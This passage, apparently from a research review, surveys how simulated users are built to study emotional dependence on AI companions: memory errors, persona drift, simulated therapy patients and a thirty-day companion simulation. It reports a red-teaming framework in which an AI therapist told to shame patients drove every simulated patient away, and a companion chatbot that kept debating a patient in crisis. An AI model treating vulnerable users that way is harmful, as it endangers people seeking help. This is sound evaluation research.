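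*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also illustrates, but does not measure, how repeated summaries can turn a mild preference into a strong one. "Dana sometimes finds it easier to tell the assistant" might become "Dana prefers the assistant" and then "Dana relies on the assistant". This error would be serious because the summaries would have created the change the researcher was looking for.

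Better summary instructions should help. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a summary prompt with instructions to record commitments, emotional states and references to shared history. A researcher could add hesitations and everyone the user mentions. Asking after every session how attached Dana has become would be risky, because the model would probably report some attachment each time.

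### Invented and outdated memories

Memory systems also store false information. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on long conversations between 20 simulated users and an assistant. Four of the five systems whose stored memories could be inspected captured between 15% and 43% of what they should have, and the fifth, MemOS, captured 74%. The researchers also had the assistant make false statements about the user, which the user never confirmed. The systems stored between 19% and 55% of these, and MemOS stored the most.

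In a simulated user, such a memory could introduce an error that compounds over later conversations. For example, the assistant might say it knows that Dana has nobody else to talk to, and the program might store this as a fact even though Dana responded only by changing the subject. Real people sometimes come to accept what others say about them, but they can also object. Recording who said what, and whether Dana agreed, would prevent some of these errors.

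Outdated memories are another problem. In HaluMem's shorter set of conversations, the systems made between 5% and 62% of the required updates correctly. When they failed, it was often because they had never stored the original fact. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, deducted points from six memory systems when their answers relied on information the user had since changed or withdrawn. The average deduction rose from 18.2 points for a week of conversations to 29.5 for three months, out of a possible total of 300.

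If Dana's sister writes back in the third week and retrieval still returns only the months of silence, Dana will keep grieving to the assistant. She will look dependent because the retrieved memories leave out her sister's reply. The same fault can hide dependence in a simulated user who starts with many friends and gradually loses them. Outdated memories keep simulated users close to their starting point, so the choice of starting persona affects the results even more.

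Researchers can check for such errors if they keep the original transcripts. Zhu and colleagues located faults by first giving the model the right entries from its own memory, and then the original passages. If the model answered correctly only with the original passages, the system had written the memory badly. A simulated user has no single correct reply, but researchers can make a similar comparison by running a late session several times with Dana's stored memories and several times with the original passages. If she begs the assistant to stay only in the runs that use stored memories, the memory system is the likely cause.

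## ADHD persona experiments: how assigned behaviour weakens during a conversation

A simulated user can also change within a single conversation, even though the persona and everything said so far are still in the prompt. A research group in Berlin measured this persona drift by having language models play people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness. ADHD suits this kind of study because psychologists already have questionnaires for it and an ordinary chat should not make it go away. The group was not studying dependence, and the simulated people talked to a neutral listener or a friend rather than an AI assistant.

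### Two measures of the same persona

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) wrote personas with high, moderate and low levels of ADHD. The descriptions differ mainly in how often the symptoms occur. For example, the high-level persona frequently struggles to pay attention, while the moderate one sometimes does. Seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the personas.

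The researchers measured each persona with 12 items from an established ADHD questionnaire, which has a self-report version and an observer version. Total scores range from 0 to 36. The model playing the persona filled in the self-report as that person. Three other models filled in the observer version after reading what the simulated person said, without seeing the persona. The self-report shows whether the model can still describe the character when asked, while the observer rating shows whether the character's traits are still evident in what the model says.

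In the first experiment, the models wrote 3,473 separate accounts of a typical workday. The assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in both measures, and differences between repeated runs under the same conditions explained about 7%. So a model that starts afresh with the same persona plays it much the same way each time.

Five psychologists, who did not know which persona was which, also rated 20 of these accounts. Their average ratings agreed closely with the models' (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), but with so few accounts the true figure could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.99. The psychologists rated only single accounts, not the longer conversations, in which agreement among the three models fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

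### What changed over 18 turns

The second experiment used 1,370 conversations, each 18 turns long, in which a neutral partner asked simple follow-up questions. The researchers took both measures after turns 6, 12 and 18.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
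| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Observers' ratings of the high-level persona fell by 3.5 points, a fifth of its score at turn 6, while its self-report did not fall. The observers' ratings fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1, 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 with Gemini 3 Pro.

The behaviour may have faded more than these figures suggest, because the observers at turn 18 read the whole conversation so far. If they averaged over everything they read, their scores of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 would mean that the last six turns would have scored about 11.4 on their own. But the length of the text may have affected their scores in some other way, which could explain part of the decline.

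### Which corrections slowed the drift

Leins and colleagues tried to stop the drift in 1,200 conversations between a student with ADHD and a friend. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker, and the models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This time, four models rated the student's visible ADHD separately for each block of four turns, on a longer scale from 0 to 54. Without any correction, the average score fell by nearly three quarters, from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last.

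To correct the drift, the program inserted a message that only the model playing the student could see, and removed it after the student's next reply. The message either repeated the whole persona or gave a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. The program sent each kind either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

In another condition, a monitoring model wrote new instructions each time, using the persona, the last four messages, and the first and latest ratings on each of the 18 items. For example, if the student had stopped getting distracted, the monitor might instruct the model playing her to lose track of a story.

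| Correction | When sent | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder | Fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Drift detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Drift detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions | Drift detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

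None of the corrections eliminated the drift. The percentages overstate the overall reduction because they cover only the decline after turn 8, when corrections could begin to work. Roughly 8 of the 20 points lost without correction had already been lost by then. Over the whole conversation, specific instructions reduced the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%.

Each message helped only briefly. When the program repeated the persona at fixed points, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points from one rating to the next if there was a repetition between them, and fell by an average of 5.2 if there wasn't. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the intervals without a repetition include the steep early decline. Repeating the persona five times instead of three hardly changed the final score.

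Sending messages when a detector found signs of drift had no consistent advantage over sending them at fixed points. A detector can respond only after the behaviour has faded, and this one did not save effort, since it sent a median of four or five messages per conversation.

The result for specific instructions needs some caution, because the same 18 questionnaire items guided the corrections and measured their success. The student may have become better at displaying the behaviours on the questionnaire without becoming a more faithful portrayal overall. The monitor also saw the recent conversation, and no condition sent specific instructions at fixed points, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of specificity from the effects of timing and what the monitor saw.

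### Why the behaviour fades

A common explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it writes the next word. The weights add up to 1, so a persona of fixed length has to compete with a growing conversation. Suppose the persona is 200 words long, each message is 50 words, and the model weighs every word equally. The persona's share is

share = 200 / (200 + 50 × number of messages)

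which is a half after four messages and an eighth after 28. Real models do not weigh words equally, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect. Leins and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2024 by Kenneth Li and others, who found drift within eight rounds of conversation and proposed a way of guaranteeing the instructions a minimum share of attention.

The ADHD studies did not measure the model's attention, and their results only partly support this explanation. Repeating the whole persona, which puts the description back near the end of the text, worked somewhat better than a reminder that only referred to it. But the stable self-reports show that the model could still use the description at turn 18 when a question required it.

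Conversation length alone is unlikely to explain the weakening. A further experiment in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared free conversations with ones in which the program asked fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework. Both kinds had nine exchanges. On the 36-point scale, the observers' score for the high-level persona fell by 4.0 points in free conversation and by 0.1 with fixed questions, a 97% smaller drop.

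Perhaps the simulated person had fewer occasions to show symptoms as free conversations went on. People are more likely to mention daydreaming when describing a lecture than when describing dinner, and observers can rate only what appears in the text. This may not fully explain the fading, because it also occurred in the experiment by Leins and colleagues, where the friend was instructed to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework. But the fixed questions were directly about inner experience and difficulties, so they may have prompted the symptoms the observers were looking for.

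The personas may also weaken because models are trained to be agreeable, which may have made the Smallville characters too polite. A student who interrupts and forgets what she was saying is not very agreeable, so the model may gradually return to its usual manner. The decline of the high and moderate personas fits this explanation, but none of the ADHD experiments tested it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after its training as an assistant. However, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports earlier findings that assistants can also drift away from their default character in long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users.

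Some drift occurs simply because a model playing the user confuses its role with the assistant's. Chat software labels each message as coming from one or the other. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) relabelled the history so that each model saw its own messages as its own and the rest as its partner's. This reduced drift in what simulated clients said about their concerns and emotions when asked, for all three models tested. Human annotators found a speaker slipping into its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations without relabelling, depending on the pair of models, and in none with it. Anyone building a simulated user should probably fix the labels before trying more complex remedies.

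Drift may also reinforce itself, because each softened message becomes an example for the next. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a result consistent with this. As conversations grew longer, two of the models tested wrote lines that matched the persona less but were more consistent with the rest of the conversation. Checking only for contradictions within the transcript would miss this drift.

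### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues also tried to remove drift through training. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, play a therapy patient, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner in casual conversation. A judge model marked whether each line was consistent with the persona, and the training rewarded consistent lines.

| Role | Consistent lines before training | Consistent lines after training |
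|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 62% | 98% |
| Student | 82% | 99% |
| Therapy patient | 66% | 90% |

The researchers summarize this as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, although these figures imply reductions of 72% to 97%. The same judge model provided both the training reward and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that model. However, human ratings of a small sample also improved.

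The patient, who most resembles an emotionally vulnerable user, was the hardest role. Simulated patients tend to recover from depression after a few kind words. Even after training, consistency fell from 95% of lines in 10-line conversations to 88% in 60-line conversations. A larger model without this training did not help. Llama 3.1 70B was consistent in 95% of its lines as a student but only 64% as a patient.

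This training can also discourage change that makes sense. One of the patients, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After the therapist patiently asks him several questions, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less put together than he pretends. The judge marked this line as inconsistent because Henry is reluctant to express emotion, though a therapist might call it progress. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes. The method therefore carries the same risk for a study of dependence as repeated reminders of the persona.

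Other researchers change the model's training. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained models on transcripts of real people in public meetings. A classifier attributed 53% to 61% of the trained models' lines to the intended speaker, compared with 26% to 38% for untrained models. However, this training did not clearly make the resemblance steadier from the beginning to the end of a simulated meeting. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests using base models, which have learned to continue text but not to be helpful. This would avoid the assistant training that makes models agreeable.

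### From one conversation to many sessions

A new session puts the persona back at the top of a short prompt. Models play the same persona much the same way each time they start, so this should restore most of the lost behaviour. If nothing carried over between sessions, Dana would drift a little in each one, but the drift would not grow from week to week.

But a persistent simulated user carries memories from one conversation to the next. Suppose Dana's reserve fades towards the end of Monday's session, and the program stores a memory of her talking freely about her divorce. On Thursday, the model's prompt includes both a persona who does not confide easily and a memory in which she does. The model could treat Monday as an exception or as the way she now behaves. These experiments did not test which happens, because every conversation started without memories.

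A simple calculation shows what might happen. Let s be the strength of a trait at the start of a session, with 1 meaning the full persona, and let r be the fraction that survives to the end. Suppose the model bases its next opening partly on the persona and partly on how Dana behaved at the end of the last session, and gives the memory a weight of w:

next s = (1 − w) + w × r × s

After enough sessions, the starting strength settles at

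s = (1 − w) / (1 − w × r)

In the first ADHD study, the high-level persona's observer score at turn 18 was 80% of its score at turn 6. In the second study's uncorrected conversations, the score in the last block was 28% of the score in the first. The weights below are invented.

| Weight of memories | Starting strength if 80% survives a session | Starting strength if 28% survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
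| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The drift levels off as long as the persona has some influence, but if memories dominate, most of the trait can be gone before a session begins. A simulation designed to let experience shape the user has to give memories considerable influence, so it is also more prone to drift inherited from earlier sessions.

If drift pulls simulated users towards average behaviour, it would also distort comparisons between them. A reserved user would open up and seem to grow attached, and a clingy user would calm down and seem to recover. The simulation would then overstate the first user's risk of dependence and understate the second's.

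Specific instructions worked best against drift, but they could do the most damage in a study of dependence. They are meant to return behaviour to its first measured level, and the monitor also has instructions for reducing behaviour that rises above that level. A similar monitor would therefore undo any growth in Dana's trust. Researchers could correct only the fixed parts of a persona, such as ADHD or writing style, and leave trust and attachment uncorrected. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can keep the fixed parts steady while trust and attachment change.

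### Asking a simulated user whether it is dependent

Studies of people usually measure dependence with a questionnaire, which a simulated user can also fill in. The ADHD results suggest that its answers may be poor evidence of how it behaves. If Dana's persona or stored state describes her as attached to the assistant, her answers can show strong attachment every week even while she writes less and ends conversations earlier. Her answers could also be reassuring because her persona describes her as independent, even while she writes to the assistant every night.

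People with ADHD also rate some of their symptoms higher than observers do, so a gap between self-reports and observer ratings is not in itself a fault. But people can report feelings that nobody else sees, whereas the model's answers draw on the description in its prompt. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave the models no persona, the models still rated themselves 14.9 out of 36 on average at turn 6, nearly as high as with the moderate persona, while observers gave them 1.4. A dependence score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score the same model gives before it has any history with an assistant.

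The problem also occurs outside role-play. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable descriptions of their own personality did not consistently predict what they did in tasks. Those tests used questionnaires designed for people, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced one about habits that language models have, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers still had almost no correlation with human ratings of their behaviour (0.09). For one trait, responsiveness, the answers correlated much more strongly with judge models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). So even if a judge model agrees with Dana that she is dependent, both could be wrong about her behaviour.

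Researchers can still use a questionnaire if they keep it out of the simulation. In their study of fixed questions, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave a questionnaire to a separate copy of each conversation, so the answers could not influence what the simulated person said next. If the simulated user has a memory store, researchers would also have to keep the answers out of it. They can then use the transcripts and session times to check whether Dana starts more conversations, stays on after saying goodnight, or stops mentioning the people she used to see.

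## Simulated therapy patients: representing the time between sessions

Someone in weekly therapy spends about an hour a week with the therapist and the other 167 elsewhere, so a program that simulates therapy patients has to represent the time between sessions, at least roughly. A study of dependence has to do the same, because Dana's friends, sleep and habits belong mostly to the time away from the assistant.

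*Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) describes SimPatient, an animated patient with a drinking problem on whom human counsellors can practise. *AnnaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates people seeking psychological counselling and has AI counsellors talk to them. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated patients with drinking problems for red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's failures, of AI therapists. None of these studies set out to measure dependence on AI.

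### How a patient changes during a session

SimPatient keeps four scores from 1 to 10: the patient's sense of control, confidence in resisting alcohol, awareness of their own behaviour, and how strongly the rewards of drinking attract them. After each counsellor message, a separate copy of GPT-4o adjusts the scores based on that message and the patient's reply. That copy's prompt includes sample lines for both ends of each scale. For confidence, a patient at 1 expects to always go back to alcohol, and a patient at 10 feels able to handle any situation without it.

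AnnaAgent changes the client's emotions and complaint (the client's own understanding of their main problem) during a session. A small model trained on real counselling conversations predicts the emotion of the client's next message. The program then varies this prediction at random, favouring similar emotions, so that clients do not all follow the same emotional path. For the complaint, another model writes a sequence of stages before the session, and after each exchange the program either stays at the current stage or moves to the next.

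A chain like this would be a poor basis for studying dependence. If it led from loneliness to needing the assistant every night, the assistant could affect how soon Dana became dependent, but not whether she did.

In the red-teaming framework, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the patient and works through five steps before each reply. It tracks ten states on a scale from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and the feeling of being a burden.

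1. Appraisal: the model compares the message with the patient's beliefs, desires and intentions. He takes the suggestion as an impossible demand that sets him up to fail.
2. State update: the model raises his hopelessness from 4 to 5.
3. Belief formation: it writes a short reason for the change, which is that the therapist ignored his struggle.
4. Emotion regulation: it chooses what he wants to do about the feeling and how. He wants to stay in control, so he distances himself by intellectualizing.
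5. Response: it writes his reply, which begins "Easier said than done."

The therapist receives only the reply, but researchers can read every step, which helps them trace a change in the patient to a particular message. The reason in step 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model writes it after changing the number and would probably produce a reason for almost any change. The scale is also coarse. One message moved this patient by a quarter of the range, whereas Shen and colleagues limit each state to a change of 0.2 a day on a scale from 0 to 1.

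### What happens between sessions

When a SimPatient session ends, a model invents an event in the patient's recovery, such as a relapse at a party. The prompt for the next session includes a summary of the event and the previous conversation. The idea came from a counsellor interviewed during the system's design, who suggested that the patient might go on a bender with friends, giving the trainee something unexpected to deal with. This is useful in training, but choosing events for this reason favours ones that cause trouble.

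AnnaAgent sorts memories by time. The current conversation stays in the prompt in full, and the program searches earlier sessions only when the conversation touches on them. To represent the time between sessions, the model playing the client fills in questionnaires about the client's physical and mental state. The program also adds a recent event, drawn at random from a collection of events that can trigger distress and matched to the client's age, gender, job and relationship status. AnnaAgent doesn't simulate the days between sessions, so the questionnaire answers can reflect only the client's description, the earlier records and what the model predicts for such a person.

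The red-teaming framework goes further and simulates a week. A model reads the persona, the patient's current states, all the transcripts and any earlier events, and writes a journal entry about what the patient did and thought. It then updates the ten states and picks any events that seem plausible from a list of ten adverse outcomes, which includes relapse, conflict with other people, dropping out of treatment and suicide. For each outcome it picks, it writes how much the patient blames the therapist, the treatment in general, their own actions or outside circumstances.

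Unlike randomly drawn events, the journal lets a conversation affect the patient's life. If the therapist persuades a patient to ring his brother, the journal can describe how the call went. But the model generates the outcome of the call, so the results partly reflect the model's assumptions about therapy.

*Psy-Chronicle* (2026) instead simulates students over a university semester, in which events depend on earlier ones and stress varies from week to week. The client knows about the week's event and what led to it, but the counsellor can learn about them only by talking to the client. If researchers write such a timeline in advance, they can give every assistant the same semester, which makes comparisons fairer, but then nothing the assistant says can change later events.

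### Four simulated weeks with six therapists

The red-teaming framework has 15 personas, one for each combination of five types of alcohol dependence and three levels of readiness to change. The five types come from a survey of 1,484 people. Each therapist treated 30 patients, with the more common types appearing more often, and the researchers planned four weekly sessions for each patient.

Two of the four therapists were versions of ChatGPT, one with almost no instructions and one with instructions for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons to change. The third was Gemini, with the same counselling instructions. The fourth was the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters. For comparison, some patients read a US government booklet about drinking instead, and others talked to an AI instructed to shame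 them and never show empathy.

All of the simulated patients who saw the harmful AI dropped out after one session, so the framework can at least distinguish cruelty from ordinary care. The other results were less clear.

| Therapist | Adverse outcomes | Suicides | Severe psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, almost no instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, counselling instructions | 262 | 1 | 2 |
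| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, counselling instructions | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Simulated patients had significantly fewer adverse outcomes with ChatGPT when it was not given the counselling instructions. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist may weaken a model's general safety training, although Gemini did much better with the same instructions. The differences in suicides were not statistically significant.

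The totals are hard to believe. Excluding the harmful AI, 13 of 150 simulated patients died by suicide within four weeks, far above the rate in any ordinary group of people in treatment for drinking problems. The table also lists 1,598 adverse outcomes, about 4.7 per completed session. A likely reason is that the prompt gives the model a list of disasters to choose from after every session. If the list were of signs of dependence, the model would probably report too many of those as well.

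The simulated weeks also determined how much therapy took place. Patients could end a session early, but only the model that wrote the weeks between sessions could make them leave therapy permanently. Of 720 planned sessions, 369 took place. Excluding the harmful AI, dropout and suicide between sessions prevented 261 of the 600 planned sessions, or 44%.

Steenstra and colleagues also leave dependency out of their ten adverse outcomes, which include dropping out, although they mention it among the common side effects of therapy. A patient who could no longer cope without the AI would come back every week and look like a success if judged by dropout.

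Steenstra and colleagues argue that some findings hold even if the simulated patients are unrealistic. In one conversation, a patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the Character.AI therapist kept debating how to get out until the patient said there was no self left to feel. A chatbot that does this to a simulated patient could well do it to a real one. This is a good argument about the therapist's behaviour, but it does not extend to what happens to the patient between sessions, because the therapist takes no part in writing those events.

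### How realistic people found the patients

Nine people with knowledge of treating addiction, six professionals and three graduate students, reviewed 30 cases from the red-teaming framework. Each case contained a first session, the patient's changing states and the week that followed. The average rating for realism was 3.77 out of 5. The statement that the patient could be mistaken for a real one scored 3.47, and one reviewer thought a patient talked like a character in a dramatic Disney film. The simulated weeks scored highest, at 4.27.

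The high rating for the weeks is compatible with the impossible number of suicides. A reviewer can reasonably find one suicide attempt after a cruel session realistic. Judging whether such events happen too often requires looking at many patients, and nobody asked the reviewers to do that. They also saw only one week per patient, so they could not judge whether the fourth session followed sensibly from the first. A separate group of nine, who tried the software for exploring the results, asked for a comparison with human counsellors, which the study does not have.

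The researchers also had the patients fill in clinical questionnaires. The patients' answers about hopelessness correlated at 0.97 with the hopelessness scores in their personas. This mostly confirms that the model can use its description. The models in the ADHD experiments could still do that after the behaviour had faded.

Two of SimPatient's authors rated 20 outputs from each part of the system. The events between sessions averaged 4.83 out of 5, the highest of the six parts. Then 18 counsellors each had three ten-minute sessions with one patient within a 90-minute appointment, so the actual gap between sessions was a few minutes spent reading feedback. They rated the realism of the changing scores at 7.9 out of 10. Several found the patient too eager to change, and one felt it couldn't lie convincingly about what it had done between sessions. Another said real patients relapse much more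 often.

So SimPatient seems to have produced too few setbacks and the red-teaming framework far too many, although the same researcher led both projects and both concern alcohol. How often simulated patients have setbacks depends heavily on how the researchers ask for them.

Wang and colleagues compared AnnaAgent with three simpler methods by measuring how closely the simulated clients' messages resembled those of real clients. AnnaAgent scored highest in five of six comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.079 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Switching off the changing emotions and complaints reduced its score from 0.669 to 0.614 on one set of consultations and from 0.491 to 0.441 on another. Removing the simulated clients' memory of earlier sessions also made them less accurate when answering questions about those sessions.

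These tests simulated a session that followed an existing record, so they provide little evidence about how a client would develop over several gaps between sessions. Wang and colleagues call their coordination of memories across sessions "rudimentary" and warn that the results of psychological experiments on AnnaAgent may not match what happens in people.

### A month in one line of text

A prompt can move the model playing Dana forward four weeks by changing only the date. She has not slept, got used to evenings without the assistant, become bored with it or had lunch with a friend unless some text describes it. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model as on standby between messages. When the next message arrives, the model can estimate the length of the wait only from explicit time markers or the amount of text.

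The amount of text is a poor guide to how much time has passed, since ten mentions of distress take up about as much space in one chat as over ten weeks. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to the distinction in the study of fiction between the time a story takes to tell and the time that passes within it. A simulated month of short chats may contain no more text than one afternoon's conversation. If the model treats the month as a single conversation, Dana may continue from her last sentence as if no time had passed. The assistant under test and the judge model can make the same mistake.

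Adding dates helps less than one might expect, because models are good at calculating how much time has passed but often fail to act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, with notes on how to prepare. The user came back 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. The researchers could read the model's reasoning for 346 of the answers. In 342 of these, the reasoning correctly placed the date in the past, yet 120 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming.

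Some models mentioned the date but failed to account for it much more often than others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 58 of 87 answers, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 84. The error was no less common after a longer absence. Some models repeated an old note to rest tonight and try again tomorrow, even though that day had already passed. A simulated Dana could similarly spend a month planning to write to her sister tomorrow.

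The error disappeared when the prompt explicitly stated that the appointment date had passed. But 54% of the answers then contained wording associated with a completed appointment, some of it hedged, although the record did not show whether the user had gone. The equivalent for Dana would be to assume that she had sent the letter.

*Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on everyday requests that break a rule about time. In one example, a patient who must stop drinking fluids two hours before arriving for sedation asks, after the cutoff, how best to drink a bottle of water. The models calculated elapsed time correctly in 92.4% of cases when asked directly, but noticed only 30.5% of the violations without a prompt to check. The best model, Claude Opus 5, noticed 84.9%. The models noticed fewer violations when everyday phrases implying the time replaced timestamps. In a smaller set of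 scenarios, stating the elapsed time reduced the share of missed violations from 66.8% to 37.4%.

An older test supports the same conclusion. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked people when an assistant should look something up again because its information might be out of date. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% for agreement with these judgments, and guessing would score 50%. Training models on such examples worked better than giving them instructions.

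All three tests used models acting as assistants. A model playing a user might do better because its instructions describe a person's life, but researchers should test this before relying on a date alone.

### How the gap can decide the result

A date stamp is the simplest way to represent a gap, but it works only if the model can infer how a month affects a person, which the tests give reason to doubt. It can also make the assistant seem to have displaced Dana's friends when it hasn't. If the program simulates only her conversations with the assistant, her memory store will contain no contact with anyone else.

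Invented events between sessions give Dana, the simulated patient, some life outside the chat, but someone has to choose the events and how often they occur. If every gap brings a relapse or a quarrel, Dana keeps getting new reasons to seek comfort, and she will probably use the assistant more. If her sister calls in the second week, Dana may not write to the assistant at all. A fair simulation would also need many weeks in which little happens.

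A third option is a rule that changes the psychological state during the gap. Suppose each session adds 0.1 to Dana's attachment to the assistant, which starts at 0, and that between sessions her attachment falls by half every H days. With sessions G days apart, the share that survives each gap is

f = 0.5^(G/H)

and her attachment after n sessions is

attachment = 0.1 × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

The table shows the result of ten sessions held three days apart, for different invented values of H.

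| Time for attachment to fall by half | Attachment after ten sessions |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.20 |
| 7 days | 0.37 |
| 28 days | 0.73 |
| Never | 1.00 |

Each session has the same effect in every row, so the rows differ only in what happens between sessions. With a three-day half-life, Dana levels off at 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many sessions she has. With no decay, she reaches 1 within a month. A rule could also make her miss the assistant more each day between sessions. Readers can see the assumption in a rule and vary it, but someone has to supply the rate, and none of these therapy systems provides one measured in people.

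The most elaborate option is to simulate the days themselves, as the Smallville program did. Dana can then sleep, work and see friends, so there are alternatives to the assistant. This takes more computation and creates many more memories, any of which may be wrong. The model must also still generate how much an evening with a colleague helps. The assumption about recovery is therefore spread over hundreds of small outputs, which makes it harder to see and change.

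The length of the gap matters too. Weekly appointments are realistic for therapy, but a chatbot is always available, and someone who is becoming dependent may return sooner. In the example with a three-day half-life, writing every day would raise Dana's attachment to about 0.48 instead of 0.20. With a fixed schedule, her attachment can't change how often she writes. Letting her choose when to write requires an assumption about how attachment affects that choice.

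To measure how much these choices matter, researchers could run the same personas and assistants with several ways of filling the gap and check whether the assistants still rank in the same order. They could also simulate the month for some users without any assistant. If Dana grows lonelier and more distressed in that version too, the cause is how the program writes her weeks.

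## A thirty-day simulation of children and young adults with AI companions

Shen and colleagues simulated daily conversations over thirty days, rather than weekly appointments, to look for risks that appear only after weeks of use. Their simulation, Theater-Stage-Judge, was published in June 2026 and has three parts. The Theater holds the story material and memories, the Stage simulates the user, and the Judge scores the transcripts.

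The researchers tested six language models as companions, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simulated users belong to four age groups: 3 to 6, 7 to 13, 14 to 18 and 19 to 29. Each age group has one risk from each of six domains, making 24 risk dimensions in total. The domains are telling what is real, trusting what the companion says, emotional dependence, social skills, values and safe behaviour. For each risk dimension, the researchers wrote three personas, with high, moderate and low vulnerability.

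6 companions × 24 dimensions × 3 personas = 432 runs

Each run lasts 30 simulated days, with at most seven turns of conversation a day. Each companion has a product identity that suits the user's age. The youngest children talk to a playmate called Bobo, teenagers to a confidante called Sister Lucy, and young adults to a very humanlike companion called Mingfei.

### One simulated day

Mia, an invented example of a user, is 16 and wants the companion all to herself. The event the program has already chosen for Day 9 is that her best friend has gone to a concert without her.

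At the start of the day, the simulation retrieves the three memories most relevant to the concert and to what Mia currently wants. It gives them to the model playing Mia, the companion and the model that writes the events. Sharing memories keeps the story consistent, but if retrieval misses last week's quarrel with the friend, both Mia and the companion lack that memory and neither can remind the other.

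Next, a model turns Mia's psychological state into an inner monologue. Given a loneliness of 0.7, it might write that nobody would notice if she stopped answering her messages. It is instructed not to mention the variables or their values, and the model playing Mia receives only the monologue. This makes her sound less mechanical, but her behaviour depends less closely on the numbers, because a loneliness of 0.6 could easily produce much the same monologue as 0.7.

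Mia and the companion then talk for up to seven turns. Afterwards, a model writes the day's memory and adds three to five keywords. Another model, called the director, reads the conversation and updates Mia's state.

The last step is to choose the next day's event. A scriptwriting model adapts stored templates into three possible continuations. For example, the friend might apologize, a classmate might invite Mia to a film, or Mia might stay up late and ask the companion to keep a secret. The program uses a fixed ratio of everyday scenes to scenes designed to provoke the risk under test.

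The choice works like a race. Each continuation has a counter that rises at an average speed v, with some random jitter, and the first to reach a threshold wins. Psychologists use such drift-diffusion models to describe how people decide. Half of the time the program draws the speed at random from between 0.1 and 1.5. Otherwise it calculates

v = 0.5 + 1.5 × (e − r)

where e is how well the event fits Mia's feelings and r is how strongly caution holds her back. If the secret has e = 0.9 and r = 0.3, its speed is 1.4. If the film has 0.5 for both, its speed is 0.5, so the secret will probably win.

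Mia's mood can reasonably affect what she does next, but the rule also lets it affect events she does not control, such as whether her friend apologizes. As Mia's craving for the companion grows, events about the companion fit her feelings better, so she gets more of them. This feedback could increase her craving even if the companion's replies did nothing to encourage it.

### How fast a simulated user can change

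The director proposes a change for each state variable, and the program applies this rule:

new value = old value + change, where the change is between −0.2 and 0.2

The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Mia's craving for attachment can therefore go from none to the maximum in five days: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1. It could be back at 0 after ten days and complete the cycle three times in a month.

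Shen and colleagues added the limit to stop a single conversation from transforming someone, and it does. But 0.2 is a setting, not a measurement of how fast attachment grows in people. With a limit of 0.05, the same increase would take at least 20 days. The amount the director usually adds matters just as much. At 0.05 a day, a user who starts at 0.3 reaches the maximum in two weeks, and one who starts at 0.8 reaches it in four days.

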